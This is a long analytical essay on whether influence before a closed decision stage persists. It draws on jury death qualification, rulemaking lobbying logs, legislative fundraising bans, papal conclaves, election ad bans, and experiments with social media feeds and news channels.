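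The effect on a whole jury is smaller than the gap between the two groups. If 17.2% of the pool votes to convict 53.3% of the time, and the rest 77.9% of the time, the average is about 74%. Excluding the first group raises it to 78%. A jury of twelve would then start with an average of 2.7 people favouring acquittal instead of 3.2. That difference is small but could matter in a close case, and death qualification applies in every capital trial, whereas heavy publicity affects only a few.

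The Supreme Court considered this research in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). An Arkansas jury had convicted Ardia McCree of murder after the judge removed eight prospective jurors who opposed execution. The jury gave him life imprisonment, so he argued that the removals had affected the finding of guilt. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, found serious flaws in the studies. Few examined verdicts, their participants were not deciding a real person's fate, and some of the mock jurors never deliberated. Most also did not account for what he called nullifiers, people so opposed to execution that they would vote against guilt to prevent it. Including nullifiers in the excluded group makes that group look more lenient, even though a court could properly keep them from deciding either guilt or the sentence.

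Rehnquist then assumed for the sake of argument that the studies were right and rejected McCree's claim anyway. He reasoned that a jury is impartial if every member can conscientiously apply the law, and that chance could have produced the same twelve people without any death qualification. He also held that the constitutional guarantee of a representative jury pool protects distinctive groups, and that people who merely share an attitude are not such a group. Finally, he found that the state had a legitimate interest in using one jury to decide both guilt and sentence.

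The argument about chance is hard to accept as an answer to the statistics. A random draw would rarely produce a jury made up entirely of strong supporters of the death penalty. A rule that makes such juries more common changes the odds for every defendant, even if nobody can point to an unfair juror in any one trial. The majority could set this aside because it treated impartiality as a quality of individual jurors, so even a perfect study showing that death qualification raises the conviction rate would not have helped McCree.

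### Advertising aimed at every future juror

Death qualification changes which values are represented on a jury, while advertising can change the values of the whole jury pool. In the late 1970s, American insurers ran magazine advertisements blaming large jury awards for higher premiums. Almost every reader was a potential juror who also paid for insurance.

In *Insurance Advertising and Jury Awards* (1979), the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus had some participants read an insurance advertisement before deciding an injury case. They awarded less for pain and suffering than participants who had not read it. The experiment supports a causal link because Loftus controlled who read the advertisement. However, it measured the effect of a single reading soon afterwards, whereas a real juror might have seen such an advertisement months earlier, or seen dozens over several years.

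Courts have tried to deal with the problem by questioning potential jurors. In *Borkoski v. Yost* (1979), the Montana Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff's lawyers to ask them about insurers' advertisements. But if a campaign has reached nearly everyone, the lawyers will find few unexposed replacements, and drawing jurors by lot, as in Athens, would not help either.

The campaigns continued into the 1980s and 1990s as part of the tort reform movement, which sought legal limits on injury lawsuits and the damages juries could award. For *Jurors' Judgments of Business Liability in Tort Cases* (1992), Valerie Hans and William Lofquist interviewed 269 jurors from 36 civil trials involving businesses. Most were suspicious of people who sued and thought there were too many frivolous claims. Juries whose members believed more strongly in a lawsuit crisis tended to award less.

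This shows that the attitude exists among real jurors and is related to their decisions, but not that advertising caused it. Some people may have acquired it from their employers, their politics or a neighbour's lawsuit. The interviews also took place after the verdicts, so a juror who had just heard a weak claim might have become more sceptical of lawsuits during the trial.

In a 2000 article on tort reform in Texas, Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin looked at the consequences for lawyers. Lawyers who represented injured people told them that years of campaigning had made jurors more hostile to their clients. These lawyers had watched juries for a long time, but they also had a financial and political interest in blaming the campaigns. Texas had changed its courts and its damages laws over the same period, so a fall in awards could have had several causes.

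Records of jury awards cannot easily show whether an advertising campaign has influenced jurors, because most claims never reach a jury. Suppose both sides expect an injury to bring $100,000 at trial, then lower their estimate to $70,000 after the campaign. The injured person will probably accept a lower settlement, and the lawyer may turn away similar clients whose cases no longer justify the expense. The claims that still go to trial may be stronger or involve worse injuries, so the average award could stay the same or rise while most injured people receive less.

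A fair test of whether an advertising campaign lowers jury awards would run the ads in randomly chosen counties, then compare settlements and verdicts there with those in other counties over several years. To blame the campaign for lower awards, researchers have to show that jurors would have decided differently without it. Death qualification is easier to study because removing opponents of execution, who acquit more often, changes the jury regardless of why they acquit.

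## Records of lobbying before the closed stage in rulemaking, papal elections and campaigns

Insurers had to advertise to a whole country because nobody knew who would sit on the next jury, but a company that wants to influence a government rule can find out which officials are drafting it and call them. American agencies keep records of many of these conversations, so the best counts of early lobbying come from federal rulemaking.

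A large number of early meetings shows that people lobby early, but not that closing the later stage displaced any lobbying. Displacement means that some of those meetings would have happened later if that stage had stayed open. Lobbyists may prefer to arrive before officials have made up their minds, whatever the rules about later contact.

### How private contacts fit into rulemaking

Congress often passes a law in outline and leaves an agency to fill in the details. The agency drafts a rule, publishes the draft so that anyone can comment in writing, and then issues a final version with the force of law. The months or years before the agency publishes the draft are called the pre-proposal stage.

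Most limits on private contacts begin only when an agency publishes a draft rule. In 2014 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended that they not restrict private conversations before publication, but that afterwards they disclose who took part in each conversation and summarise the discussion. ACUS reasoned that early conversations help officials gather information and find compromises, and are less likely to do harm than later ones. The Clinton administration had already told agencies in 1995 to scrap most of their restrictions on early contact.

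Under this approach, officials can keep talking to lobbyists after the draft appears, provided they disclose it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and telephone companies, comes closer to a real closed stage. According to FCC guidance, nobody except members of Congress may contact the commission in the week before its monthly public meeting about the matters it is due to decide. The ban lasts until the commission releases the text of its decision. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *FCC Proposes Changes to Ex Parte Lobbying Rules* (2010) adds that some permitted private meetings took place during the ban, mostly at the FCC's request.

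Courts give agencies another reason to settle matters early. If a final rule differs too much from the draft, a judge may require a fresh round of comments, so officials want the draft to be nearly finished. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) cite the political scientist William West's point that, ironically, procedures meant to hold agencies to account can push decisions to an earlier stage that those procedures barely cover. Lobbyists would have good reason to focus on that stage even if nobody limited later contacts.

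### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

Wagner and colleagues examined 90 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Each limited toxic emissions from one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Law students used the index of each rule's official file to classify the contacts with outside groups. According to a review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the pre-proposal stage lasted a little under four years on average. Another 18 months passed between the draft and the final rule.

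The EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts per rule before it published a draft. These included 84 informal communications with industry, such as calls, letters and meetings, and 86 exchanges with regulated companies through the EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule. Public interest groups averaged 0.7, so the EPA recorded no contact with them on at least a quarter of the rules.

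The total is less striking over the whole stage, because 84 communications in nearly four years is fewer than two a month. The imbalance is much harder to dismiss, although it shrank later in the process.

| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draft | 84 informal communications per rule | 0.7 per rule |
| Comments on the draft | 81% of comments | 4% of comments |
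| Petitions and lawsuits after the final rule | 9 rules challenged by industry alone | 4 rules challenged by these groups alone, and 7 by both sides |

The EPA had no duty to record early contacts, so its files are incomplete. Former staff suggested that officials who logged contacts did so regardless of who made them. If so, the totals are too low, but the imbalance in who made contact is real.

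Officials seek out industry partly because they need its help. To set a limit, the EPA must know how a type of factory works and how little the cleanest ones emit. One official interviewed by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese feared writing ridiculous rules because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Companies can take advantage of this. Another interviewee, from a corporate office, had spent about nine months preparing a 300-page document that included a ready-made regulation. The company gave it to the agency before officials had really started work, and the interviewee thought it had "a tremendous impact".

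Wagner and colleagues could not test whether early contacts affected the 90 rules they studied. Industry seems to have been talking to the EPA before a first draft existed, so nobody knows what officials would have written on their own. They could only compare each published draft with the final rule. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by dropping a requirement, and rules with more comments from industry had more such changes. The EPA rejected about a third of the comments that asked for a weaker rule and more than half of those that asked for a stronger one.

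These changes followed written comments during the public stage. They count against the strongest version of the argument about early influence, in which everything important is decided before that stage. If companies had got all they wanted in the draft, they would have had little left to ask for. But the students' classifications of the changes were often inconsistent, and the researchers could not tell large changes from trivial ones. The EPA might also have expected pressure and published a tougher draft than it meant to adopt.

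Lobbying also continued after the final rule. The EPA later revised about 70% of the rules, on average five times each and mostly without another round of comments. A company can threaten a lawsuit that would delay a rule for years, then negotiate a settlement in private. A ban on private contact between the draft and the final rule would therefore still allow lobbying before and after that period.

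Public interest groups had little part in writing the rules, but they had more success using the courts to make the EPA issue them. According to the Jotwell review, 73% of the rules came out after a judge had set the EPA a deadline at the request of such a group.

### Transport rules and the Volcker Rule

Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, came closer to measuring what early contact achieves. She studied 19 rules at seven transport agencies. For each rule, the agency had taken the unusual step of publishing questions and inviting comments before writing a draft. Yackee's team telephoned a sample of the people who had responded at that stage and asked whether they had also spoken to officials privately. Of the 126 who answered, 49 said they had, most of them face to face.

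Yackee then checked whether the agency had moved in the direction each person wanted, towards more regulation or less. After allowing for the involvement of Congress and the White House, she estimated that people had a 58% chance of getting the change they wanted without private contact and an 82% chance with it.

The conversations may not explain the whole gap. People who had private contacts were also more likely to give officials data and suggested wording, which might have helped them even without the conversations. Officials may also prefer to talk to people they already agree with. The measure of success was rough, because when an agency dropped a planned regulation, everyone who had wanted less regulation counted as successful. The interviews took place in 2006 and 2007, and some concerned rules that agencies began in 1999, so people may have misremembered whom they spoke to.

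Government bodies, mainly state transport departments, made up 39% of those who reported private conversations. Businesses made up 31%, and a mixed group of unions, academics, campaigners and private citizens made up another 31%. Because business did not dominate these contacts, the EPA's extreme imbalance is a poor guide to rulemaking in general.

Agencies abandoned seven of the 19 rules, six of them before publishing a draft. Private contact was associated with a 41-point rise in the chance of success for abandoned rules, compared with 18 points for rules that went ahead. Only 41 people in the analysis had commented on abandoned rules, so this is only tentative evidence of a kind of early influence that studies of final rules will miss.

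The Volcker Rule, part of the law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, restricts banks from trading for their own profit and from investing in hedge funds. Congress left important definitions to regulatory agencies, which voluntarily published logs of their meetings. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, used the logs to count meetings from July 2010 until just before the agencies proposed a rule in October 2011. Financial firms had 351 meetings, and their law firms, trade associations and lobbyists had another 68. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, almost as many as the 31 held by unions, campaigners and others likely to favour a strict rule. Those 31 included visits by Paul Volcker and the two senators who had sponsored the measure.

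Krawiec counted each organisation separately, so one meeting with 27 financial institutions added 27 to the total. Public interest groups often attended together too, so both sides had fewer meetings than were counted.

The public could also write in before the draft, and the agencies received about 8,000 letters, of which 7,316 were nearly identical copies of a form letter. Most of the other citizens' letters were short and angry and did little to help officials decide which trades to ban, while the industry's were long and closely argued. Krawiec had thought that hedge funds might support a strict rule, since banks' trading desks compete with them, but the funds asked for a narrow interpretation that would let banks keep investing in them.

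Krawiec's figures show attempts at influence but not whether they worked. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* examines share prices in the hours after the Federal Reserve announced rules under the same law. Meetings and comments were associated with tens of billions of dollars in abnormal returns, which are changes in share value that the wider market doesn't explain. Investors may have concluded that lobbying had paid off. But firms with the most at stake probably lobby the most, and their shares would react strongly to the rules even without lobbying.

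Successful lobbying by banks does not necessarily make a rule worse. Richard Pierce, who reviewed Krawiec's article for Jotwell, suggests that pressure from regulated firms might usefully offset officials' own preference for regulation, though he says researchers still need to test this.

### Testing for displacement

None of these studies compares an agency before and after it limited later contacts, so none can show displacement. A proper test would count contacts in both stages, before and after the change, and compare them with those at a similar agency that made no change. Suppose an agency has 200 private contacts before its drafts and 100 after them. It bans the later ones, and the early ones rise to 260. If early contacts rose by 10% at the similar agency, 20 of the extra 60 would probably have happened anyway. The other 40 would suggest that 40% of the 100 banned contacts moved to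 the earlier stage, whereas the estimate without the comparison would be 60%.

Even then, the test would measure contacts, not influence. When a conversation moves earlier, its effect has more time to fade, as in the simple decay model, but the conversation may also reach officials while they are still undecided.

The FCC would be a good place to start, because it has a closed week and a log of the meetings held before it. Researchers could also study agencies that change their rules on private contacts. The Surface Transportation Board (2017), which regulates railways, reconsidered its general ban on such contacts during rulemaking. If early contacts fall after an agency lifts a ban like this, the ban had probably caused some of them.

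State legislatures offer the closest thing to a before-and-after test. The Associated Press (2016) reported that more than half the states limit fundraising while the legislature is in session. Some states restrict only lobbyists, while others restrict all donors, according to *Contributor Beware* (2026), a law firm's guide. These laws limit donations during the session but still let lobbyists talk to legislators.

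After two legislators pleaded guilty to taking bribes, Hawaii adopted one law that bans legislators from holding organised fundraisers during the session and another that bans lobbyists from donating during the session or just before or after it. Blair (2025), in *Campaign Reform Is Forcing Lawmakers To Raise More Cash In Non-Election Years*, used fundraising schedules to show that legislators held five times as many fundraisers in the summer of 2023 as in the summer of 2019, before the laws. Neither year had an election. In May 2025, less than a month after the session ended, more than three dozen members of the state's House of Representatives held events on three consecutive nights and raised about $190,000. Scot Matayoshi, one of the members, acknowledged that the ban on fundraisers during the session was a major factor in the timing.

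This is evidence of displacement, and the legislator's explanation strengthens it. But Blair had no comparison state, and the House had gained many new members, who may have needed money and allies. He also counted events rather than dollars, so the comparison can't show how much of the lost session money the summer events replaced. The fundraisers moved to the months after the session, but in a legislature that meets every year, those months also come before the next session.

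Donations in other states also cluster around the ban. The Associated Press found that Virginia's legislators raised about $2.5 million each January from 2007 to 2015 in the days before the session. WVTF's *Fundraising Moratorium Sets Scramble Around General Assembly Session*, a public radio report, reports donations of $870,000 in the days before one session and $1.8 million in the month after it. Texas has banned donations around its sessions since 1987. The Texas Tribune's *For Donors, the Political Season Comes to an End* (2012) describes the "late train", a rush of donors making peace with the election's winners before the ban begins.

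The deadline probably explains why so many donors give in the first days of January. But without figures from before these bans, nobody can tell how much of the money would otherwise have been given during the session, or not given at all.

### What happens before a conclave

Researchers can't run a similar comparison for papal elections, because cardinals have usually voted in isolation since the thirteenth century. The evidence about modern conclaves consists of a few public facts and many recollections.

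Cardinals may exchange views before a conclave but may not promise votes. In 2025 they held twelve general congregations, formal meetings about the state of the Church in which cardinals too old to vote may also take part. Journalists reported private dinners as well. Outsiders supplied dossiers, including the *College of Cardinals Report*, a website by two Catholic journalists that described possible candidates and their views on disputed questions. A group representing survivors of clerical abuse published information on how cardinals had handled accusations.

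Many of the electors came from distant countries and hardly knew one another, so they had good reason to talk and to read about one another. On the second day of the conclave they elected Robert Prevost, who became Leo XIV. This doesn't show that lobbying took place earlier because the conclave would be closed. The rules provide for general congregations before the vote, and electors would presumably want to meet the candidates under any system.

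The best-known example of early influence is a speech that Jorge Bergoglio, then archbishop of Buenos Aires, gave to a general congregation a few days before the 2013 conclave. He spoke for only a few minutes and urged the Church to go out to people on the margins of society. Several cardinals later said the speech had impressed the electors, and some accounts credit it with his election as Pope Francis.

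He already had supporters, however. In a book published in 2024, Francis said that he had received 40 of the 115 votes at one point in the 2005 conclave. The Vatican journalist Gerard O'Connell reported that Bergoglio's allies met just before the 2013 conclave and counted about 25 likely votes, and that Bergoglio received 26 on the first ballot. He needed 77 to win, so even if the speech won him all 26, most of the support he needed came after isolation had begun.

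It is easy to establish that these preliminaries happened, but secrecy makes their effect much harder to judge. The Vatican announces the general congregations, and anyone can look up which pope appointed a cardinal. But electors swear not to reveal the voting, and the ballots are burned. Explanations of a result come from cardinals who speak anonymously or years later, and who already know who won. Dozens of cardinals speak before a conclave, and few people have any reason to remember an impressive speech by someone who got no votes.

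The earliest influence on a conclave is the pope's choice of cardinals, which is also the easiest to document. Francis had named 108 of the 133 electors in the 2025 conclave. A candidate needed 89 votes, so Francis's appointees could have elected a pope on their own. Like death qualification in American courts, appointing cardinals influences the outcome by determining who votes, without having to change anyone's mind.

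Even a pope who names many of the electors has less control over the succession than one might expect. John Paul II and Benedict XVI had named every elector in the 2013 conclave, and those electors chose Francis, who took the Church in a rather different direction.

### Early votes and last-week advertising bans

In an election, many people may have voted before the closed stage begins. Facebook stopped accepting new political advertisements in the United States on 27 October 2020, a week before the presidential election. By then, about 70 million of the nearly 160 million eventual voters had cast their ballots. Facebook's parent company, Meta, introduced a similar restriction on 29 October 2024, when about 50 million people had already voted.

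A restriction in the last week did nothing to protect the decisions of early voters, who had seen only the earlier part of the campaign. This may matter less than one would expect from the numbers, because committed supporters of a party have little reason to wait. Campaigns still have to reach undecided early voters sooner, as the model by Acharya and colleagues predicts, but they would do so even without an advertising ban.

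In Australia, television and radio stations may not carry election advertisements from the end of the Wednesday before a Saturday vote, but the ban does not cover the internet. About half of voters in the 2022 federal election voted before polling day. A party could reach many of them by advertising before the ban began, and could keep advertising online to the rest.

Facebook's restriction also let an advertisement keep running if it had appeared at least once before the deadline, and in 2020 campaigns could still change how much they spent on it. A campaign could prepare dozens of advertisements, show each to a few people, and spend money on the most useful ones in the final week. In some of its preloaded advertisements, the Trump campaign told people that election day had arrived, and Facebook said these broke its rules. Technical faults also blocked some advertisements that campaigns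 had submitted in time.

A campaign loses less by loading an advertisement early than by moving its persuasion to an earlier week, because the advertisement can still reach voters on the last day, so its effect has no extra time to fade. The campaign mainly loses the ability to respond to late news. This fits Facebook's stated purpose for the restriction, which was to stop new claims from appearing when opponents had too little time to answer them, not to give voters a quiet week.

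The preloaded advertisements show that campaigns prepared for the deadline. To measure how much advertising the deadline displaced, researchers could compare the number of new advertisements in the days before it with the number on the same days in an election without a restriction. Facebook's public archive of political advertisements begins in 2018, so the only earlier national election it covers is a midterm, which is a poor match for a presidential race. Researchers would also need to look beyond Facebook, since campaigns could move the money to television or, in 2024, to the social network X.

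### Keeping a public log

The usual remedy for hidden early lobbying is a public log of contacts, and the FCC has one of the more detailed systems. Its *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?* explains that summaries of private meetings are generally due within two business days and must list everyone present and describe any new data or arguments. Under the older rules, which the FCC tightened in 2011, lobbyists had to file a notice only if they said something that was not already in their written submissions, so a company could repeat its case at ten meetings without disclosing any of them.

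Most agencies have no such duty before they propose a rule, and ACUS recommends leaving disclosure of these contacts up to them. Yackee sees arguments for and against requiring disclosure. A log would help the public and the courts see what influenced a draft, but it would add another procedure and might discourage people from giving officials information they need. She also cites research on government budgets suggesting that privacy may help early bargaining if the later stages are open. That argument is weaker in rulemaking if the draft is nearly final when it appears, because less is then left to decide in the open stage.

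Logs have been very useful to researchers. Krawiec could count the Volcker meetings only because the agencies had published them, and the EPA study depended on contacts that officials had chosen to record. There is less evidence that logs change who gets a hearing. The financial industry and its representatives accounted for 93% of the Volcker meetings even though the agencies were making them public. The imbalance might have been worse if the meetings had been kept private, but publishing a bank's appointments does not give a small campaign group more lawyers to make its case.

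A log can also shift lobbying elsewhere. If it covers an agency but not the White House office that reviews the agency's drafts, lobbyists have a reason to go to that office instead.

The most useful log would record arguments as well as names, and would be published while others can still reply. An environmental group that learns in March what a manufacturer told the EPA in February can respond before officials finish the draft. If the group finds out four years later, when the EPA opens its file, officials may already have built the whole draft around the manufacturer's figures.

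## Field experiments that switch an influence off late

Isolation removes earlier influence only if people's views drift back once the source is gone. Several large field experiments have tested this with sources that people had used for years. Researchers changed people's social media feeds, or paid them to leave a platform or switch news channels, and compared them with people who carried on as before. Participants stayed at home among their usual friends and newspapers, so each experiment removed only one influence.

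### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Facebook and Instagram use feed algorithms, software that selects and orders the posts a user sees. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 US election campaign that gave some volunteers a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, for three months instead. These participants spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But participants' political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

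In a second experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) reduced how much people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. With 23,377 participants, the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight of their main measures of political attitudes.

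The most drastic experiment comes closer to a closed stage, because it cut people off from a whole platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of these users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay away for the first week only, so the groups' treatment differed only in the last five weeks. On a typical day in that period, 15% to 20% of the first group used the platform, compared with nearly 90% of the second.

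Those who left participated less in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online. People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news. Their positions on political issues and their trust in the election hardly moved, and the researchers could rule out changes of more than 0.04 standard deviations. The only hint of a larger effect was in reported votes, where leaving Facebook seemed to reduce Donald Trump's support by about as much as if 1.3% of his voters had switched to Joe Biden. This effect is harder to believe because the estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, and participants' opinions of Trump barely changed.

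All three experiments were part of a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### Two explanations for finding nothing

Switching an influence off can produce a null result either because the influence never had an effect or because its effect lasted. Suppose that people who have never used a feed algorithm score 50 on an opinion scale. If the algorithm has no effect, its long-term users also score 50 and stay there when they lose it. If the algorithm moved them to 55 in their first few months and the change lasted, they stay at 55. In both cases, a researcher who compares users who lost the algorithm with users who kept it finds no difference, and so can't tell from that comparison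 whether isolation was unnecessary or came too late.

Talia Stroud, who helped lead the Meta project, accepted that the second explanation was possible. *Tweaks to social media algorithm have minimal impact on opinion, studies find* (Marks, 2023) reports that when an interviewer suggested the damage might already have been done, she called this "one fair assessment". She also thought that three months might have been too short, and that changing one source of information may not matter when people have so many others.

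Nyhan and colleagues say that their design could not capture the effects of earlier Facebook use. For ethical reasons, they reduced people's exposure to like-minded content rather than increasing it, so they could not see what an increase would have done. They also compared how the change affected newer users and people who had joined years before. If opinions settle early, one might expect newer users to respond more, but they did not. This counts a little against the second explanation, but the analysis was exploratory, and even the newer users had been on Facebook before the experiment began.

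The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that effects too small to detect over a few weeks could also add up over years. Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They cite research showing that this hostility has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Their estimate, though uncertain, would therefore equal about eighteen months of growth.

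To separate the two explanations, researchers need to study people who are not yet using the algorithm. Switching it on would leave them at 50 if it has no effect and move them towards 55 if it has one.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithmic feed off and turning it on. They didn't need the company's help because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In July 2023 they recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. Of these, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly half therefore had to switch. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said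 they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched gave 4.7 percentage points more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off changed each of these by about one point or less, well within the range of chance.

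| Opinion after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After only seven weeks, new users of the algorithm held much the same views as long-term users, as one would expect if the algorithm has most of its effect early and that effect lasts. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that they had expected some effect but not such a one-sided one.

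Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change in either direction. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that views on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than seven weeks to change.

Switching off was tested on more people than switching on, with 3,759 starting on the algorithm and 1,206 starting without it, so a small sample does not explain its null result. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Given the margin of error, switching off moved views back by no more than about a quarter of that amount. If 80% of the influence survived each week, as in the simple model, nearly four fifths of it would have disappeared in seven weeks.

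### Why the effect might outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because of the accounts people followed. A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, whereas X's algorithm adds posts from others. The algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists. Long-term users who lost it still followed much the same accounts as those who kept it, and about 10% of both groups followed conservative accounts.

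Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The recordings showed what new users of the algorithm would have seen if they had gone back to the chronological feed. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end of the experiment, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

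Slow forgetting would also produce a null result when the algorithm is switched off, but the opinion would then outlast the posts that shaped it. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the influence instead renews itself, which the simple decay model leaves out. A user may forget each post within days but read another from the same activist the next morning. Cutting users off from the activists' accounts as well as the algorithm should therefore weaken the opinion.

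The deactivation experiment of 2020 offers a rough test, since people who left Facebook also lost contact with the pages and friends they followed there. If those accounts had been sustaining their political views, the views should have started to change, but they hardly did. Gauthier and colleagues point to the possible fall in Trump's vote, and to an earlier experiment in which leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced political polarisation. The 2018 result supports their explanation better, but it came from a much smaller sample. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook had less effect on people's views in 2020 because people encounter politics everywhere during a presidential campaign. Participants also spent about a quarter of the time they saved on other apps, including Instagram, YouTube and Twitter.

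A late change can still affect people who have used a platform for a long time. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. The researchers used an AI model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, then moved these posts up or down in users' feeds for ten days. This changed how users felt about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues had found no such change after switching off the whole algorithm for seven weeks. Removing one harmful kind of content may therefore achieve more than switching off a whole algorithm, which also changes how much news and entertainment people see.

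### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested whether regular viewers of a partisan television channel would change their minds if they watched its rival. In 2020 they recruited 763 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News, 92% of whom called themselves Republicans, according to Columbia Journalism Review. They paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead during September, while the other 459 kept their usual habits. *Changing the channel*, in Yale Alumni Magazine, reports that the paid group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

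That month, CNN concentrated on Covid and the integrity of the election, and Fox on race and protests. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, meaning that a channel chooses what to report by whether it helps the side it favours. Viewers who switched learned a good deal about the topics CNN covered and became more moderate on them, according to PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published study. They also trusted Fox less. After the payments stopped, some of the changes faded.

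This is evidence against the idea that long exposure fixes people's opinions for good. These viewers had chosen Fox and watched it regularly, yet a month of CNN shifted some of their views. But they also heard things on CNN that Fox had left out, much as jurors at a trial hear a defendant's side after months of hostile headlines. Sequestration on its own only removes news, so it resembles only half of the experiment.

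The fading can also support either side. A month of persuasion may wear off, which would reassure a court worried about a recent burst of publicity. But the viewers' opinions moved back towards those they had held before the experiment, when they had been watching Fox for longer. Perhaps the older influence had never gone away, or perhaps viewers turned Fox back on. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by keeping some of the viewers away from both channels for the following months, though few Fox viewers would agree to that, even for $15 an hour.

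### No measurement before the first exposure

The X experiment has the same gap as the Meta studies. Before the 3,759 people who began the experiment on the algorithm first used it, nobody surveyed them, so nobody knows whether it had ever changed their views. The evidence that it had comes from other participants, who switched it on in 2023. Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) overstates the findings by saying the effects "are shown to persist" after users return to a chronological feed. The researchers did not move the newly exposed group back and survey it again. They inferred persistence from the null result for long-term users and from the accounts that new users had followed.

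That inference is less safe because users had sorted themselves into the two groups, which were not alike. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, used X more for serious news, and were more likely to have a college degree (63% versus 56%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to even out such differences and got the same results, but they accept that they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For instance, someone who wants control over what they read might be more likely to choose a chronological feed and might also react more strongly to losing it.

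Because the algorithmic feed is the default, many people in the chronological group had probably used it before. Their views still moved during another seven weeks on it, although those weeks should have made little difference if its effects always lasted. Perhaps they had left the algorithm almost at once, or its earlier effects had worn off. X may also have changed the algorithm since they last used it, as platforms can do without telling anyone.

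The effects of switching the algorithm on are also small and imprecisely estimated, with plausible ranges of 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 1.8 to 13 points for views of Zelensky. Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the change, with little sign of any among Democrats. The results cover only active American users of one platform in the summer of 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the journalism professor Ramón Salaverría adds that a seven-week study cannot show what years of exposure would do.

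A better experiment would start with people new to a platform. Researchers would survey them, give them the algorithm for a few months, then switch it off for a random half and survey everyone again. A third group could switch it off and also unfollow the accounts they had found through it, which would separate slow forgetting from renewed exposure. The main obstacle is sample size. Gauthier and colleagues had 580 new users of the algorithm, but if the algorithm moves opinion by 0.12 standard deviations, distinguishing full persistence from the loss of half the effect would take roughly 4,400 people in each group, unless earlier surveys made the estimates more precise.

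## How long the influence of AI conversations lasts

Unlike the studies of long-term social media users, experiments on AI persuasion usually record people's opinions before the persuasion begins. Some researchers also question participants again weeks or months later to measure how much of the effect remains. Most of these experiments test one or two short conversations, so they show more about how fast influence fades than about how much influence a citizen would bring to an assembly after years of using AI.

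### From one week to one month

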